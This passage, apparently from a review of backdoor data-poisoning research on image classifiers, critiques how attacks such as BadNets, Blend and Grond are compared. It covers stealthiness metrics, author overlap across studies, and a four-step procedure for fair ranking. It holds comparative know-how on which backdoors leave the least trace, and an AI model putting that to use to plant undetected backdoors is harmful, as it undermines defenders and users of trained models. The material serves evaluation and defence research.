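On Tajalli and colleagues' image transformer, the trade-off between *ℓ*₂ and the silhouette score disappears. Among the four data-poisoning attacks with an ASR above 80% on it, BadNets had both the lowest *ℓ*₂ and the lowest silhouette score, 0.263. On ResNet18, at the same poisoning rate of 5%, BadNets had the highest silhouette score of the five attacks. Different feature metrics rank the attacks differently here as well, since BadNets had a higher DSWD on the transformer than Blend or Adap-Blend. Without a backdoor, the transformer classified only 80.6% of clean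 images correctly, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18, so it may not represent the stronger transformers that people use.

### Overlapping authors

Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek co-wrote three of the main recent comparisons: the 2025 paper that introduced Grond, the 2025 review of defences by Abad and colleagues, and the 2026 study by Tajalli and colleagues. Behrad Tajalli also co-wrote the review. When the three papers agree, they should therefore not count as three independent confirmations.

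This doesn't mean the results favour Grond unfairly. The review repeats the claim that Grond is stealthy in all three places, but Tajalli and colleagues qualify it and report some poor results for the attack. For example, its ASR was only 1.81% on Imagenette at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

A bigger concern is that Xu and colleagues designed Grond to avoid a high UCLC, the bound on a channel's sensitivity, which is also one of the metrics used to evaluate it. Its good results on UCLC are therefore unsurprising, as are those on TUP, which is partly calculated from UCLC. On TAC, which does not use UCLC, Grond's results across repeated runs overlapped with those of other attacks. The finding that Grond leaves little trace in the weights would be more convincing if another group confirmed it with a metric unrelated to the attack's design.

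Wu and colleagues' paper shares no authors with these three papers. But Tajalli and colleagues used the BackdoorBench software for BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, so any error in that software could affect both sets of results. They published their own code and many of the backdoored networks, which makes it easier for outsiders to check their work.

### An order of work

A sound comparison can proceed in four steps:

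1. Fix the access. Compare attacks that the same attacker could carry out against the same victim, and record any remaining differences, such as who assigns the labels. This can leave very little to rank. Zhao and colleagues point out that a participant in vertical federated learning would not normally know what the model is for or what its classes mean. When they ruled out such knowledge, none of the existing attacks qualified.
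2. Require success. Use the same dataset, architecture and number of poisoned images, and set a minimum ASR and clean accuracy before looking at the footprints. List the attacks that fail instead of giving them a stealthiness score. Test more than one poisoning rate, because extra poison can backfire. Wu and colleagues found that some defences based on fine-tuning worked better against heavily poisoned networks than against moderately poisoned ones.
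3. Report each place separately. For inputs, include a pixel metric and a perceptual one, and measure the training trigger and the later trigger separately. For features and weights, use more than one metric and give the values for a clean network where possible. Do not rely on descriptions such as "invisible". Wu and colleagues put Blend in that category, but the people in Nguyen and Tran's study recognized almost all the blended images.
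4. Keep the trade-offs visible. Repeat the training and treat differences smaller than the usual variation as ties. Rank one attack above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and leave the other pairs unranked. If a decision requires a single score, choose the shares according to what the defender can inspect, and show which attack would win under other reasonable choices.
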